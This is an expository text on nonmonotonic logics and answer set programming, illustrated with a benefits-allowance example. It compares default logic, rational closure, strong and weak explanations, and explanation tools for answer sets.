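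People reason like this all the time. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, describe someone who goes to a campus café at one o'clock to find Professor Jones, because she usually has an espresso there after lunch. On the way he meets people streaming out of the building, hears that the fire alarm has gone off, and no longer concludes that she is there. It was still sensible to set out without first ruling out a fire alarm. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes such reasoning as filling the gaps in incomplete information.

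### Default rules

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. His default rules have the form A : B / C. If A is established and B is consistent with everything one accepts, infer C. (Logicians often call B the default's "justification", which is yet another use of that word. "Consistency condition" is clearer.) Two defaults express the allowance rule, with ab, short for "abnormal", meaning that the exclusion of students applies:

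- l : ¬ab / e. If her income is low, and it is consistent to assume that the exclusion does not apply, she is entitled.
- s : ¬c / ab. If she is a student, and it is consistent to assume that she does not care for a child, the exclusion applies.

The hard part is what B has to be consistent with, since the accepted statements include those that the defaults themselves produce. Reiter's solution was to guess the outcome and then check it:

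1. Guess a set E of accepted statements.
2. Discard every default whose consistency condition contradicts E. Treat the others as ordinary rules, "from A infer C".
3. Derive everything that follows from the facts by these rules and classical logic.
4. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, meaning an acceptable set of conclusions.

In variant B, suppose the guess contains e but not ab. Both consistency conditions hold, so both defaults become ordinary rules and yield ab as well as e. The result differs from the guess, so the guess fails. If the guess contains ab but not e, step 2 discards the first default, the other yields ab, and the result matches the guess. This is the only extension, and she isn't entitled in it.

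A drafter might try the simpler defaults l : e / e and s : ¬e / ¬e, so that people on low incomes are normally entitled and students normally aren't. Variant B then has two extensions, one with e and one with ¬e, because neither default has priority. Brewka and colleagues get the same result for a professor who chairs a department, if professors normally teach and chairs normally don't. Making the student rule strict (s → ¬e) settles variant B but brings back an earlier problem in variant A, where the office infers from the applicant's low income that she is not a student. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on how the drafter writes the defaults, and ensuring that such systems draw the right inferences is still an open challenge, according to the 2023 review.

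Two other logics from the same period handle exceptions differently. John McCarthy's circumscription keeps ordinary formulas, here l ∧ ¬ab → e and s ∧ ¬c → ab, but considers only the models in which as little as possible is abnormal. The drafter has to specify which other statements may vary between the models being compared. If c may vary in variant B, the models in which the student cares for a child are preferred, because nothing is abnormal in them. The office would then pay her because of a child nobody has mentioned.

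Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic adds an operator K, "it is believed that". The allowance rule becomes K l ∧ ¬K ab → e, so an auditor can read in the rule itself that it applies only if ab is not believed. One weakness is that the formula Kp → p allows a set of beliefs in which the only ground for believing p is that belief itself.

### Answer sets

In answer set programming, the two defaults become a program of two rules:

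- **Allowance rule:** e ← l, not ab
- **Exclusion rule:** ab ← s, not c

The arrow means "if", and the comma means "and". The expression "not ab" uses default negation, so it is true if the program can't derive ab. The facts on file make up the rest of the program.

Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, give the standard definition of an answer set, which uses a simplified program called the Gelfond–Lifschitz reduct. For rules like these, the procedure is:

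1. Guess a set M of atoms (simple statements such as l or e).
2. Delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in M.
3. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. What is left is the reduct.
4. Find the smallest set of atoms that satisfies the reduct, by applying its rules to the facts until nothing new appears.
5. If this set is M, then M is an answer set.

| Variant | Guess M | Rules in the reduct | Smallest set | Answer set? |
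|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {l, e} | e ← l; ab ← s | {l, e} | Yes |
| B | {l, s, e} | e ← l; ab ← s | {l, s, e, ab} | No |
| B | {l, s, ab} | ab ← s | {l, s, ab} | Yes |
| C | {l, s, c, e} | e ← l | {l, s, c, e} | Yes |

Each variant has exactly one answer set. The office pays in A and C and refuses in B, as the drafter presumably intended. In B the program fails to derive e, which the office treats as grounds for refusal even though the program doesn't prove ¬e.

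If parliament later also excludes prisoners, the drafter adds one rule, ab ← p, and leaves the allowance rule unchanged. In classical logic, the drafter would have to change the allowance rule itself.

The travel refund also follows in variant A if the drafter writes its rules as t ← s and t ← not s. The reason is then that nothing shows the applicant to be a student. If her student card arrives next week, she keeps the refund, but now because she is a student. The payment was correct, although the letter may have given a false reason for it. The classical explanation, "whether or not you are a student", avoids this problem.

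Pearce's equilibrium logic uses here-and-there logic (HT) to define the same answer sets, and it also works for formulas that aren't written as rules. An equilibrium model is an HT model ⟨T, T⟩ for which no ⟨H, T⟩ with H a proper subset of T is also a model. Roughly, T contains what the office assumes, and H contains what it can establish on that assumption.

Suppose the office in variant A assumes {l, ab}, so that the exclusion applies. Both rules hold in ⟨{l, ab}, {l, ab}⟩, but they also hold in the smaller model ⟨{l}, {l, ab}⟩, because the allowance rule doesn't apply if ab is true "there". Nothing therefore supports ab, and ⟨{l, ab}, {l, ab}⟩ is not an equilibrium model. If the office assumes {l, e} instead, the smaller candidate ⟨{l}, {l, e}⟩ breaks the allowance rule, since l is true and e is missing "here", and ab is true neither "here" nor "there". So e has support, and {l, e} gives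 the only equilibrium model.

### When the reason is that nothing is on file

In variant A the decision depends on "not ab", which holds because nothing on file shows that the applicant is a student. According to Eiter and colleagues, s(CASP), a system for running such programs, expresses such steps as "there is no evidence that". The office's letter might read: "You qualify because your income is low and we have no evidence that you are a student."

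Databases rely on such reasoning routinely. Under the closed-world assumption, every atom that doesn't follow from the data counts as false:

CWA(Γ) = Γ ∪ {¬a : a is an atom that Γ does not entail}

Brewka and colleagues give the example of a flight database. If it lists no direct Delta flight from Chicago to Dallas at 5 pm, a query returns the answer that there is none. But the database may contain an error, and the answer changes once somebody adds the flight.

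This is reasonable because airlines list all their flights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a similar example from Moore, in which I infer that I have no sister because I would certainly know if I had one. Both inferences assume that the source would contain the fact if it were true. The allowance program has no such premise, and "not s" is true whether the office has searched a complete register of students or has never asked. The absence of a record is a good reason if the office can show that it looked where the record would have been. Otherwise the office is only following a policy of paying people when in doubt, which may be sensible but provides no evidence about this applicant.

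An office can often make an applicant's silence more informative. As the encyclopedia notes, leaving something out can by convention communicate that it isn't so. If the form has a box for students and explains that an empty box means "not a student", an empty box is close to a statement by the applicant, and the office could record ¬s.

The woman in variant A has little to contest while she is being paid, but she may need the stated reason later if the office finds out that she was a student and wants its money back. She can then point out that the office paid because it had no information that she was a student, and that it never asked her.

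Missing information does more harm in variant B, where the student is refused partly because no child is on record. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating such an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a birth certificate and proof that the child lives with her. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, for example that the form never asked about children. If the letter mentions only that she is a student, she is unlikely to think of either. It should say, "You are a student, and we have no record that you care for a child."

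Answer set programs can also use classical negation, so the drafter can use "not s" or ¬s to express either reading of "except students". This choice determines who bears the risk of an incomplete file, and the office should be ready to defend it separately from the logic.

### Why a minimal set no longer explains

Morris (2021) points out in *Propositional Defeasible Explanation* that minimal sets work as explanations in classical logic because that logic is monotonic. With defaults, other information in the file may undo the conclusion.

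In variant C, l and the allowance rule are enough to derive e, because a program with only these two statements can't derive ab. Adding s and the exclusion rule removes e, and adding c restores it. Variant B also contains l and the allowance rule. "Because your income is low" would therefore explain a payment to one student even though it is equally true of another who gets nothing.

Gerhard Brewka and Markus Ulbricht proposed a notion that avoids this, called strong explanation. Let K be the whole knowledge base, with all its facts and rules. A subset S of K is a strong explanation of e if e follows from every set S′ with S ⊆ S′ ⊆ K, and no smaller subset has this property. In variant C, we can test two candidates by adding the other statements:

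| Added statements | l and the allowance rule | l, c and the allowance rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | e follows | e follows |
| s | e follows | e follows |
| The exclusion rule | e follows | e follows |
| s and the exclusion rule | **e does not follow** | e follows |

Any strong explanation of e must contain c, because s and the exclusion rule would remove the conclusion if c were absent. The only strong explanation here consists of l, c and the allowance rule, so the letter has to mention the child. This is the fact the applicant most needs to hear, because she will lose the allowance if she stops caring for the child while still a student.

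Strong explanations have two gaps that matter to an office. First, the strong explanation leaves out the exclusion rule, and the allowance rule doesn't mention children, so a reader can't tell why the child is relevant. The office should print the exclusion rule as well. Second, in variant A the strong explanation consists only of l and the allowance rule, because nothing else on file could undo e. It doesn't mention the missing record of study, on which the decision depends. Nothing else in the file would change the conclusion, but a student card that arrives tomorrow could, so the office has to provide a separate list of the absences it relied on.

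Strong explanations also take more computation to check. With 20 other statements on file, there are over a million sets S′, although a program need not always go through them one by one. *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), which applied the same idea to contradictions before anyone used it for explanations, notes that checking all the larger sets appears to take more work than the classical test. A program for general default logic also cannot look only at the defaults that seem relevant to a question. Brewka and colleagues explain that an extension must apply every applicable default, so in the worst case the program has to examine them all.

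Morris applied the notion of strong explanation to rational closure, a method that ranks default rules by how specific they are and discards the more general ones when they conflict. Her example has three rules: things that walk typically don't fly, pigeons typically fly, and pigeons typically walk. Together they imply that a walking pigeon typically flies. The rule that pigeons typically fly is enough to imply this by itself, but not once the rule about things that walk is added, because neither rule is then more specific than the other. The strong explanation also includes the rule that pigeons typically walk, which makes pigeons a special kind of walker and so gives priority to the rule that they fly.

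This explanation is better because it shows why one rule overrides the other. But Morris also found strong explanations that rely on statements the method had discarded on its way to the conclusion. These explanations guarantee the result but don't describe how the program reached it.

### Several answer sets, or none

Some programs have more than one answer set. Eiter and colleagues take an example from the tale of the Bremen Town Musicians, in which the owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and the donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it. Guessing that he sells it gives a reduct that supports the guess, and so does guessing that the donkey is a musician.

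The same can happen with benefits. Suppose people on low incomes can get the allowance unless they get a grant (g), and the grant unless they get the allowance:

- e ← l, not g
- g ← l, not e

The answer sets are {l, e} and {l, g}. A conclusion follows sceptically if it is in every answer set and credulously if it is in at least one, much as with AR and brave answers. Here l follows sceptically, but e and g follow only credulously. Since every answer set contains one of the two benefits, the office can write: "You are entitled to either the allowance or the grant. Please tell us which you prefer."

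If the program instead prints the first answer set it finds, the applicant's benefit depends on the order of the search, and nobody can give her a reason for the result. Programmers can also create such choices deliberately with a choice rule, which lets the program include a statement or leave it out. Eiter and colleagues consider a statement included this way "justified by the choice" and see no better explanation. That may be acceptable for deciding which of two equally suitable officials handles a case. When money is at stake, the applicant can fairly demand that a person make the choice or that the rules state a criterion for it.

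A program may also have no answer set. Imagine that a drafter restricts the allowance to people who receive no benefit (b), while another rule counts the allowance as a benefit:

- e ← l, not b
- b ← e

If the office assumes that the applicant receives no benefit, the rules give her the allowance, which is a benefit. If it assumes that she receives one, nothing supports the assumption. The rules therefore have no answer set. Every statement then trivially belongs to "all" answer sets, so a program that doesn't check for this case could report anything as a sceptical conclusion, much as with explosion in classical logic. Using only defaults of the form A : B / B avoids this, because they always have at least one extension, but Brewka and colleagues note that they can't express all the ways in which defaults interact.

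Adding a fact can remove the problem, which is impossible for a contradiction in classical logic. If the applicant already receives housing benefit, b is on file, and the program has a single answer set, {l, b}, which contains no allowance. The drafter's mistake may therefore go unnoticed for years if the office tests its rules only on people who receive housing benefit.

Defaults don't replace repairs either. If the office enters s and ¬s as facts in variant D, every answer set contains both. *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* classes such a program as inconsistent too.

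### Are provisional reasons good enough?

One could object that a default gives the applicant only a provisional reason. The office tells her that she qualifies, but could withdraw that conclusion after seeing one more document, whereas adding premises to a classical proof cannot make it invalid.

However, many of the reasons that people give each other are provisional in this sense. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that a claim may meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Judges have to rule on the facts that the parties present, which are incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Dancy holds a similar view of moral reasons. The pleasure an action would give is usually a reason for it, but becomes a reason against it if the people pleased are enjoying the suffering of others. A logic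 that presented such reasons as conclusive would misdescribe them.

If the applicant turned out to have a student card, the office would have to change its decision under classical logic too, by deleting a premise. She loses the allowance under both logics, but with defaults the rules already specify which new facts would change the decision, so the office can tell her about them in advance.

The reply doesn't determine when a decision becomes final. A court's judgment becomes final even though its reasons were open to defeat, because the law limits appeals. An office that uses defaults similarly needs a rule about how long new information can change a decision and whether the applicant must repay what she has already received.

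## Properties of inference and what they mean for explanations

Nonmonotonic logics are named for a property they lack, monotonicity. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor observed in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that researchers had described such reasoning almost only by this lack, and they looked for properties it should still have. These properties matter in an office because clerks save a conclusion in the file, colleagues build on it and applicants send documents that confirm it, and none of this should overturn the decision.

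In the table, C(Γ) is again the set of conclusions from Γ, and Cn(Γ) is the set of classical ones.

| Property | Definition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | If p is in C(Γ), then C(Γ ∪ {p}) ⊆ C(Γ) | A conclusion reached in stages doesn't follow from the file |
| Cautious monotony | If p is in C(Γ), then C(Γ) ⊆ C(Γ ∪ {p}) | Confirming what the office already believed changes the decision |
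| Rational monotony | If q is in C(Γ) and ¬p is not, then q is in C(Γ ∪ {p}) | A fact the office had never ruled out overturns the decision |
| Supraclassicality | Cn(Γ) ⊆ C(Γ) | The applicant proves something classically that the program won't accept |
| Compactness | If p is in C(Γ), then p is in C(Γ′) for some finite Γ′ ⊆ Γ | No finite list of reasons is enough |

Cut and cautious monotony together are called cumulativity: adding a conclusion to the premises changes nothing.

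### Saving a conclusion in the file

Answer set programming satisfies cut but not cautious monotony. Turner, in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*, gives an example due to Jürgen Dix:

- a ← not b
- b ← c, not a
- c ← a

In a benefits office, a could mean that the applicant gets the allowance, b that she gets the grant, and c that she is on the register of beneficiaries (not that she has a child). She gets the allowance unless she gets the grant. If she is on the register, she gets the grant unless she gets the allowance. If she gets the allowance, she goes on the register.

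The only answer set is {a, c}. To get the grant she would already have to be on the register, and only the allowance can put her there. If a clerk then saves c as a fact, {a, c} is still an answer set, but so is {b, c}, because the grant rule can now apply without the allowance. Only one of the two sets contains the allowance, so it is no longer certain, although nothing about the applicant has changed. If the program prints the second set, its explanation will cite her place on the register, even though she was registered only because of the allowance, which that set leaves out.

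Turner notes that adding p as a fact preserves every answer set that already contains p. A certain conclusion holds in every answer set, so adding it as a fact can create new answer sets but can't destroy old ones. The program may therefore lose other certain conclusions, but it never gains any.

The cause is a loop in which the allowance depends on the absence of the grant, the grant depends on the register, and the register depends on the allowance, so the allowance depends on its own absence. Turner proves that if a finite program of such rules has no loop with an odd number of "nots", adding one of its conclusions to it leaves its answer sets unchanged. François Fages had already proved that such a program has at least one answer set. A drafter can check for these loops by computer before the office adopts the rules. The allowance rules pass this check, but the rule that restricted the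 allowance to people without benefits fails it.

Even in a cumulative logic, it isn't safe to save a conclusion without recording how it was derived. Cumulativity guarantees that adding a conclusion to the current file won't change what can be derived from it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to information the office adds later. In variant A, adding e to the file changes nothing today. But if the applicant's student card arrives tomorrow, the program will still derive e, because e is now a fact.

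Cut would fail for an office that accepts any conclusion that is probable enough, even though the property may look obvious. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent. Of 100 applicants on low incomes, 90 are not students, and 81 of those 90 are entitled. None of the ten students is. The office may infer from an applicant's low income that she is not a student (90 per cent), and from both facts that she is entitled (90 per cent). But only 81 per cent of applicants on low incomes are entitled, which is below the threshold, so the office can't infer entitlement from low income alone. The explanation as a whole is therefore unacceptable, although each step in it is acceptable.

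### Which new facts may overturn a decision

Rational monotony is more demanding than cautious monotony, and more useful to an applicant. It implies that if a new fact p overturns a decision, the office must already have concluded ¬p. The office's full list of conclusions therefore contains the negation of every single fact that could overturn the decision. Without rational monotony, the list might omit some of these negations. In variant A, the office could write: "We have assumed that you are not a student. Please tell us if this is wrong."

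Circumscription, which minimises abnormality, violates even a weaker requirement. Suppose an office assumes that no exception applies to an applicant and leaves open whether she lives abroad. It would have to drop this assumption if it learned that an exception applies exactly when she lives abroad, and also if it learned that one applies exactly when she doesn't. One of these two statements must be true, so the office would lose its assumption by learning whichever one is. Kraus and colleagues, who give an abstract version of this example, think that no rational reasoner should behave this way.

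Whether supraclassicality is a merit depends on whether the office can keep its premises consistent. Without it, an applicant may derive the travel refund from the two refund rules by a classically valid proof and then find that the program doesn't accept it, as can happen in intuitionistic logic. But a supraclassical logic inherits explosion, which means that every conclusion follows from inconsistent premises.

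Compactness, one of the two properties in Lindström's theorem, guarantees that every conclusion has a finite explanation. Turner's paper gives a program with infinitely many rules that lacks this guarantee. The rules make each statement aₘ true if c is false and some later aₙ is false. The whole program has no answer set, so c trivially belongs to every answer set. But every finite part has exactly one answer set, which doesn't contain c, so no finite set of rules explains c. An office with a finite file and finitely many rules doesn't have this problem.

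Decidability matters more in practice. A logic is decidable if some procedure can always determine, in finite time, whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Propositional classical logic is decidable, but first-order logic is not. A program can search for a first-order proof, but the search may never end if no proof exists. Defaults make this worse, because applying one requires showing that the contrary can't be proved. Answer set solvers usually avoid the problem by considering only finitely many individuals.

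Even a decidable question can take too long to answer, and the two possible answers aren't equally hard to justify. The office can show that a conclusion is *not* certain by producing one answer set without it, which anyone can check quickly using the reduct. Showing that the conclusion *is* certain means ruling out every such answer set, and there may be no short proof of that. It may therefore be easier to explain "we can't be sure" convincingly than "you are certainly entitled".

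### Rational closure and the penguin

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (KLM) write p |~ q for "if p, normally q". Their central system has six rules:

- **Reflexivity:** p |~ p.
- **Left logical equivalence:** if p and r are classically equivalent and p |~ q, then r |~ q.
- **Right weakening:** if p |~ q and q classically entails r, then p |~ r.
- **And:** if p |~ q and p |~ r, then p |~ q ∧ r.
- **Or:** if p |~ r and q |~ r, then p ∨ q |~ r.
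- **Cautious monotony:** if p |~ q and p |~ r, then p ∧ q |~ r.

Cut follows from these rules. The rules also have a natural model, in which some possible situations are more normal than others, although two situations need not be comparable. In this model, p |~ q means that q is true in all the most normal situations where p is true, that is, those for which p is false in every more normal situation. Kraus and colleagues prove that the relations obtained in this way are exactly those that obey the six rules, given a technical condition that matters only when there are infinitely many situations.

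The rule Or covers the "either way" reasoning behind the travel refund. Reiter's default logic lacks this rule. For example, if students and apprentices each normally get a discount, neither default applies to someone listed in the file only as "a student or an apprentice". Kraus and colleagues concede that Or fails if p |~ q means "if p is all I know, I may suppose q", but they reply that a drafter who means this should write the reference to knowledge into the drafted rule.

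The system also excludes two familiar rules, transitivity and contraposition, because adding either would make it monotonic. Transitivity derives p |~ r from p |~ q and q |~ r, and contraposition derives ¬q |~ ¬p from p |~ q. The usual counterexample to transitivity is that penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins normally don't.

The six rules don't determine which conclusions to draw from a given set of defaults. Rational closure, due to Lehmann and Magidor, does this and also satisfies rational monotony. Everett (2021), in *Explanation for KLM-Style Defeasible Reasoning*, uses these statements to illustrate it:

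- Penguins are birds (strict).
- Birds normally fly.
- Birds normally have wings.
- Penguins normally don't fly.

The procedure for deciding whether penguins fly is as follows:

1. Treat every "normally" as if it were strict. There could then be birds but no penguins, since a penguin would both fly and not fly.
2. Move the defaults about penguins to a higher rank. Repeat the test on the defaults just moved, until none of them needs to move again. Here the two defaults about birds stay at rank 0, and the one about penguins is at rank 1.
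3. Starting from rank 0, discard whole ranks until a penguin is possible. Here, rank 0 has to go.
4. Use classical logic on what remains. Penguins don't fly.

The allowance rule fits this scheme if the drafter writes out whom each default covers.

| Rank | Default | Variant it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People on low incomes are normally entitled | A: pay |
| 1 | Students on low incomes are normally not entitled | B: refuse |
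| 2 | Students on low incomes who care for a child are normally entitled | C: pay |

In variant B the program derives ¬e, whereas the answer set program only fails to derive e. The program's conclusions also include its assumptions, as rational monotony requires. In variant A it concludes that the applicant is not a student, and in variant B that she has no child. The first conclusion also followed in classical logic when the drafter wrote separate strict rules, but here it is only a default, and the program withdraws it when her student card arrives.

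Rational closure discards a whole rank of defaults at once, so it no longer concludes that penguins have wings. In the same way, if people on low incomes normally get a free bus pass, a student who is refused the allowance would also lose her bus pass, although no rule excludes students from it. She would have good reason to complain. Giovanni Casini and colleagues proposed relevant closure, which discards only the defaults involved in the conflict, so she would keep the pass. But Everett notes that it doesn't satisfy all the KLM properties, and it takes more computation because the program has to find all the minimal sets of defaults behind the conflict. I think the lost bus pass is the more serious problem for an office, because a logic can satisfy every KLM property and still give an indefensible decision.

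### Weak justification

The ranking also helps to explain decisions. Chama, Wang and colleagues, in *Defeasible Justification for KLM-Style Logic*, run the procedure as far as step 3 and then look for classical minimal sets among the statements that remain. Everett calls the result a weak justification. (In the terms used here it is an explanation, like the "justifications" of description logic.)

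Chama and colleagues add a special kind of penguin that does fly. In classical logic, the conclusion that special penguins fly follows from either of two minimal sets of statements. One contains only the rule that special penguins fly, and the other contains the rules that special penguins are penguins, penguins are birds and birds fly. The second set gives a bad reason for a true conclusion, since the same rules would imply that ordinary penguins fly too. Rational closure has discarded the rule that birds fly by this stage, so only the first set remains.

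In variant C, the weak justification is likewise just the rule at rank 2, which mentions the child.

A weak justification doesn't show why one rule took precedence over another. Strong explanations sometimes do, but Everett found that they can depend on how the rules are worded. Suppose birds are normally vertebrates and normally fly, and penguins are normally birds. If a single rule describes penguins as flightless vertebrates, one strong explanation of why penguins are vertebrates is that they are birds. If the drafter splits that rule in two, this is no longer a strong explanation, although the rules mean the same thing. Everett prefers weak justifications because they are more predictable, and knows of no efficient way to compute strong explanations. An office could print the weak justification together with the overridden rules, which the program has already identified: "Students are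 normally excluded, but this does not apply to students who care for a child."

Weak justifications can also be combined. Everett proves that if one set explains why an applicant gets the allowance and another explains why she gets a bus pass, the two sets together establish both, though they may contain more than is necessary.

### A monotonic base for answer sets

Answer set programming does badly when judged by the KLM rules. Kraus and colleagues call cumulativity and three of their other rules "rock-bottom properties without which a system should not be considered a logical system". They add that this view may only reflect how little they know about weaker systems.

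Answer sets also fit poorly with classical logic. Consider two programs with one rule each:

- e ← not ab
- ab ← not e

If "not" is classical negation, both rules mean "e or ab", so they are equivalent. But the first program has the answer set {e} and the second has {ab}. An auditor who used classical logic to rewrite the first as the second would turn a grant into a refusal.

Cabalar and Pearce suggest comparing a nonmonotonic logic with whichever monotonic logic underlies it, and for answer sets that is here-and-there logic (HT). Let L(Γ) be everything that follows from Γ in a monotonic logic L. Then L is a deductive base for C if three conditions hold for every Γ:

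- **Sublogic:** L(Γ) ⊆ C(Γ). Whatever follows in L also follows in the nonmonotonic logic.
- **Left absorption:** L(C(Γ)) = C(Γ). Applying L to the conclusions adds nothing.
- **Right absorption:** C(L(Γ)) = C(Γ). Applying L to the premises beforehand changes nothing.

Classical logic fails right absorption for answer sets, as the two programs show. HT satisfies all three conditions. It distinguishes the two programs because a model in which e is true only "there" satisfies the second rule but not the first.

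Two programs Π and Π′ are strongly equivalent if they give the same results whatever is added to both, that is, if C(Π ∪ Γ) = C(Π′ ∪ Γ) for every Γ. If L is a deductive base, programs that are equivalent in L are strongly equivalent. For answer sets the converse also holds when L is HT, so programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in HT. *A Polynomial Translation of Logic Programs with Nested Expressions into Disjunctive Logic Programs* reports a result by de Jongh and Hendriks that every logic between HT and intuitionistic logic plus the axiom ¬p ∨ ¬¬p can replace HT in this test.

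An office can use strong equivalence to replace a rule with a clearer one in its explanations. The condition l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) → e is equivalent in HT to a pair of simpler rules:

- e ← l, not s
- e ← l, c

The office can therefore show each applicant only the rule that applies to her, and the two rules together will remain equivalent to the original after any later amendment.

The same pair leads to the same decisions in variants A to C as the program with the exclusion rule (e ← l, not ab and ab ← s, not c), but the two programs aren't strongly equivalent. If parliament excludes prisoners by adding ab ← p, a low-income prisoner who is not a student loses his entitlement under the longer program but keeps it under the shorter one. The test in HT can show this difference before any amendment, because only the longer program has a model in which someone has a low income, is excluded for some other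 reason and isn't entitled. The shorter version may be fine in a letter about a decision already made, but it shouldn't be used in guidance that is meant to stay correct after an amendment.

A deductive base also indicates which conclusions a clerk may save. If p follows from the file in HT, the file with p is strongly equivalent to the file without it, so adding p changes no conclusions, now or after any later addition. In Dix's program, c doesn't follow in HT, because the program has an HT model where only b is true. The allowance in variant A doesn't follow in HT either, because it rests on a default. The office should save conclusions like these only with a record of their grounds, and recompute them when the file changes.

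### Explaining in shared terms

A deductive base also allows a useful definition of interpolation. Suppose β follows from α. An interpolant is a statement γ that follows from α, entails β and uses only vocabulary that α and β share. For example, the tax office has records of wages and employers that imply the applicant's income is low (l). The benefit office wants to establish that she is entitled to the benefit (e) if its rule l → e holds. The only term the two share is l, so l is the interpolant. The tax office needs to tell the benefit office only that her income is low, and the benefit office can explain its decision without seeing a payslip.

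In a nonmonotonic logic, β may not follow from α even when γ follows from α and β follows from γ. *Interpolable Formulas in Equilibrium Logic and Answer Set Programming* therefore requires β to follow from the interpolant γ in the monotonic base, which guarantees that β follows from α. Gabbay, Pearce and Valverde prove that such interpolants always exist in propositional equilibrium logic, and for practically all finite programs that current solvers accept. The proof mostly shows that an interpolant exists and gives little help in finding one that an applicant would understand.

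### Is having a base enough?

A result about other formalisms somewhat weakens the case for HT. In *Consequence Operators of Characterization Logics*, Baumann and Strass study monotonic logics that detect strong equivalence in another formalism, as HT does for answer sets. They had previously proved that every formalism in their general framework has such a logic when knowledge bases are finite. Even an ad hoc formalism could therefore have one, so the existence of such a logic is not in itself evidence of a formalism's quality.

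However, Baumann and Strass describe the logics their general construction produces as unwieldy and not very informative. HT has simple models, a known set of axioms and a history going back to Arend Heyting in 1930. Cabalar and Pearce ask for a *known* underlying logic, and much of their argument depends on the logic being known. An auditor can use HT to check a replacement without first studying answer sets. But HT doesn't restore cautious monotony, so an office that uses answer sets still has to check its rules for odd loops.

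### Do people reason by these rules?

An explanation may fail to convince people who don't accept its steps, even if the logic is sound. In *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, Baker, Denny and colleagues (2020) tested the KLM rules on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and kept 29 of 30 responses, rejecting one because the participant had submitted twice. Participants saw each rule as a short story, for instance about students and homework or the weather, and again with letters in place of the content. They answered yes or no to the proposed conclusion and explained why.

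| Rule | Accepted as a story | Accepted with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Or | 76% | 59% |
| Cautious monotony | 72% | Under 50% |
| Left logical equivalence | 55% | Under 50% |
| Rational monotony | 72% | 7% |
| Transitivity | 72% | 66% |
| Contraposition | 17% | 41% |

Baker and colleagues counted a rule as matching human reasoning if at least half the participants accepted it in both forms. Of the KLM rules they tested, only Or met this criterion. They left out their questions on right weakening and And, which didn't express the rules properly. One question was whether *some* highly trained dogs are vicious, given that highly trained dogs are typically police dogs and no police dogs are vicious.

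The figures are weak evidence even about what people accept. Half is also the expected score if everyone guesses, and 29 people guessing at random would give at least 17 yeses, the result for Or with letters, about 23 per cent of the time. The large gaps between stories and letters suggest that many participants judged whether the conclusion was plausible rather than whether it followed. One of the abstract questions also asked whether "If A then B" and "If C then A" yield "If C then B", without saying "normally". A participant who answered yes was reasoning correctly by classical logic and wasn't necessarily endorsing transitivity for defaults.

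The researchers also classified the participants' explanations as "normative" if they used only the information in the question or noted that something holds typically but not always, and as "descriptive" if they also drew on outside information. Because most were normative, the researchers infer that KLM reasoning has a normative relationship with human reasoning. But classifying where people found their reasons can't establish that the rules are good ones.

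A larger and better survey couldn't establish that by itself either. Transitivity was popular in both forms, yet an office that adopted it for defaults would conclude that a student on a low income is entitled because people on low incomes normally are. The penguin remains a counterexample to the rule no matter how many people accept it. What people accept is relevant to Carnap's requirement of similarity, and if most people rejected a rule, that would be a reason to ask whether it captures what "normally" means.

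Such data can help more directly with the wording of explanations. Only two of the 29 participants accepted rational monotony when it was expressed in letters, but 21 accepted it in a story. An applicant is therefore more likely to follow "Your new address doesn't affect your allowance" than the general rule that makes it true.

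## Turning answer sets into explanations

Cabalar and Pearce's third type of condition concerns whether a logic can support explanations that people can follow step by step. This is hard for answer set programming because a solver finds answer sets by guessing and checking. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, point out that the obvious answer to "why this solution?" is only that it fulfils the requirements of an answer set.

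In their 2026 survey, Eiter and colleagues list fifteen methods for explaining answer sets. Most of these reconstruct the reasons after the solver has finished. They give a valid derivation of the decision from the rules, but not necessarily the one the solver used. An office can still use them to show that a decision follows from its rules, but it can no longer say that the explanation is the derivation that produced the decision.

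### What happens to the exclusion

Most methods explain an atom by drawing a graph of the rules and facts that support it. They treat ordinary conditions in much the same way but differ in how they handle "not". In variant C, the file contains l, s and c, and the rules are `e ← l, not ab` and `ab ← s, not c`. The allowance (e) follows only because the child (c) stops the exclusion (ab) from applying, so a good explanation should mention the child.

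*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, a tool that lets drafters attach a text to each rule and assembles these texts into an explanation. Its current version uses support graphs, defined in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023). A support graph gives each true atom one rule that produced it, with arrows from the atoms that the rule requires. The graph ignores conditions with "not", so in variant C its only arrow runs from l to e, and the letter would read "You are entitled because your income is low". That reason also applies to the student in variant B, who has a low income but is refused.

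Cabalar and Muñiz deliberately leave out these conditions. In their example, a light is on because somebody pressed the switch and nothing is abnormal, such as a blown fuse, a broken bulb, or a blackout without a generator. A full explanation would have to deny each of these, and could even include the odd remark that nothing prevents there being a generator. For the light, "somebody pressed the switch" is clearly better. But the applicant in variant C is a student, and only her child keeps her from being excluded. The letter should include that exclusion because it came so close to applying.

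The system s(CASP) does report it. As Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, it starts from the question and works backwards through the rules. It also compiles "dual" rules that state when a conclusion fails. The exclusion rule has two duals:

- not ab ← not s
- not ab ← s, c

To prove e, the system needs l, which is on file, and "not ab", which the lower dual provides. In English, the proof tree reads roughly as "She is entitled because her income is low and there is no evidence that she is excluded, because she is a student and cares for a child." The system found the answer by building this proof, so here the explanation matches the process.

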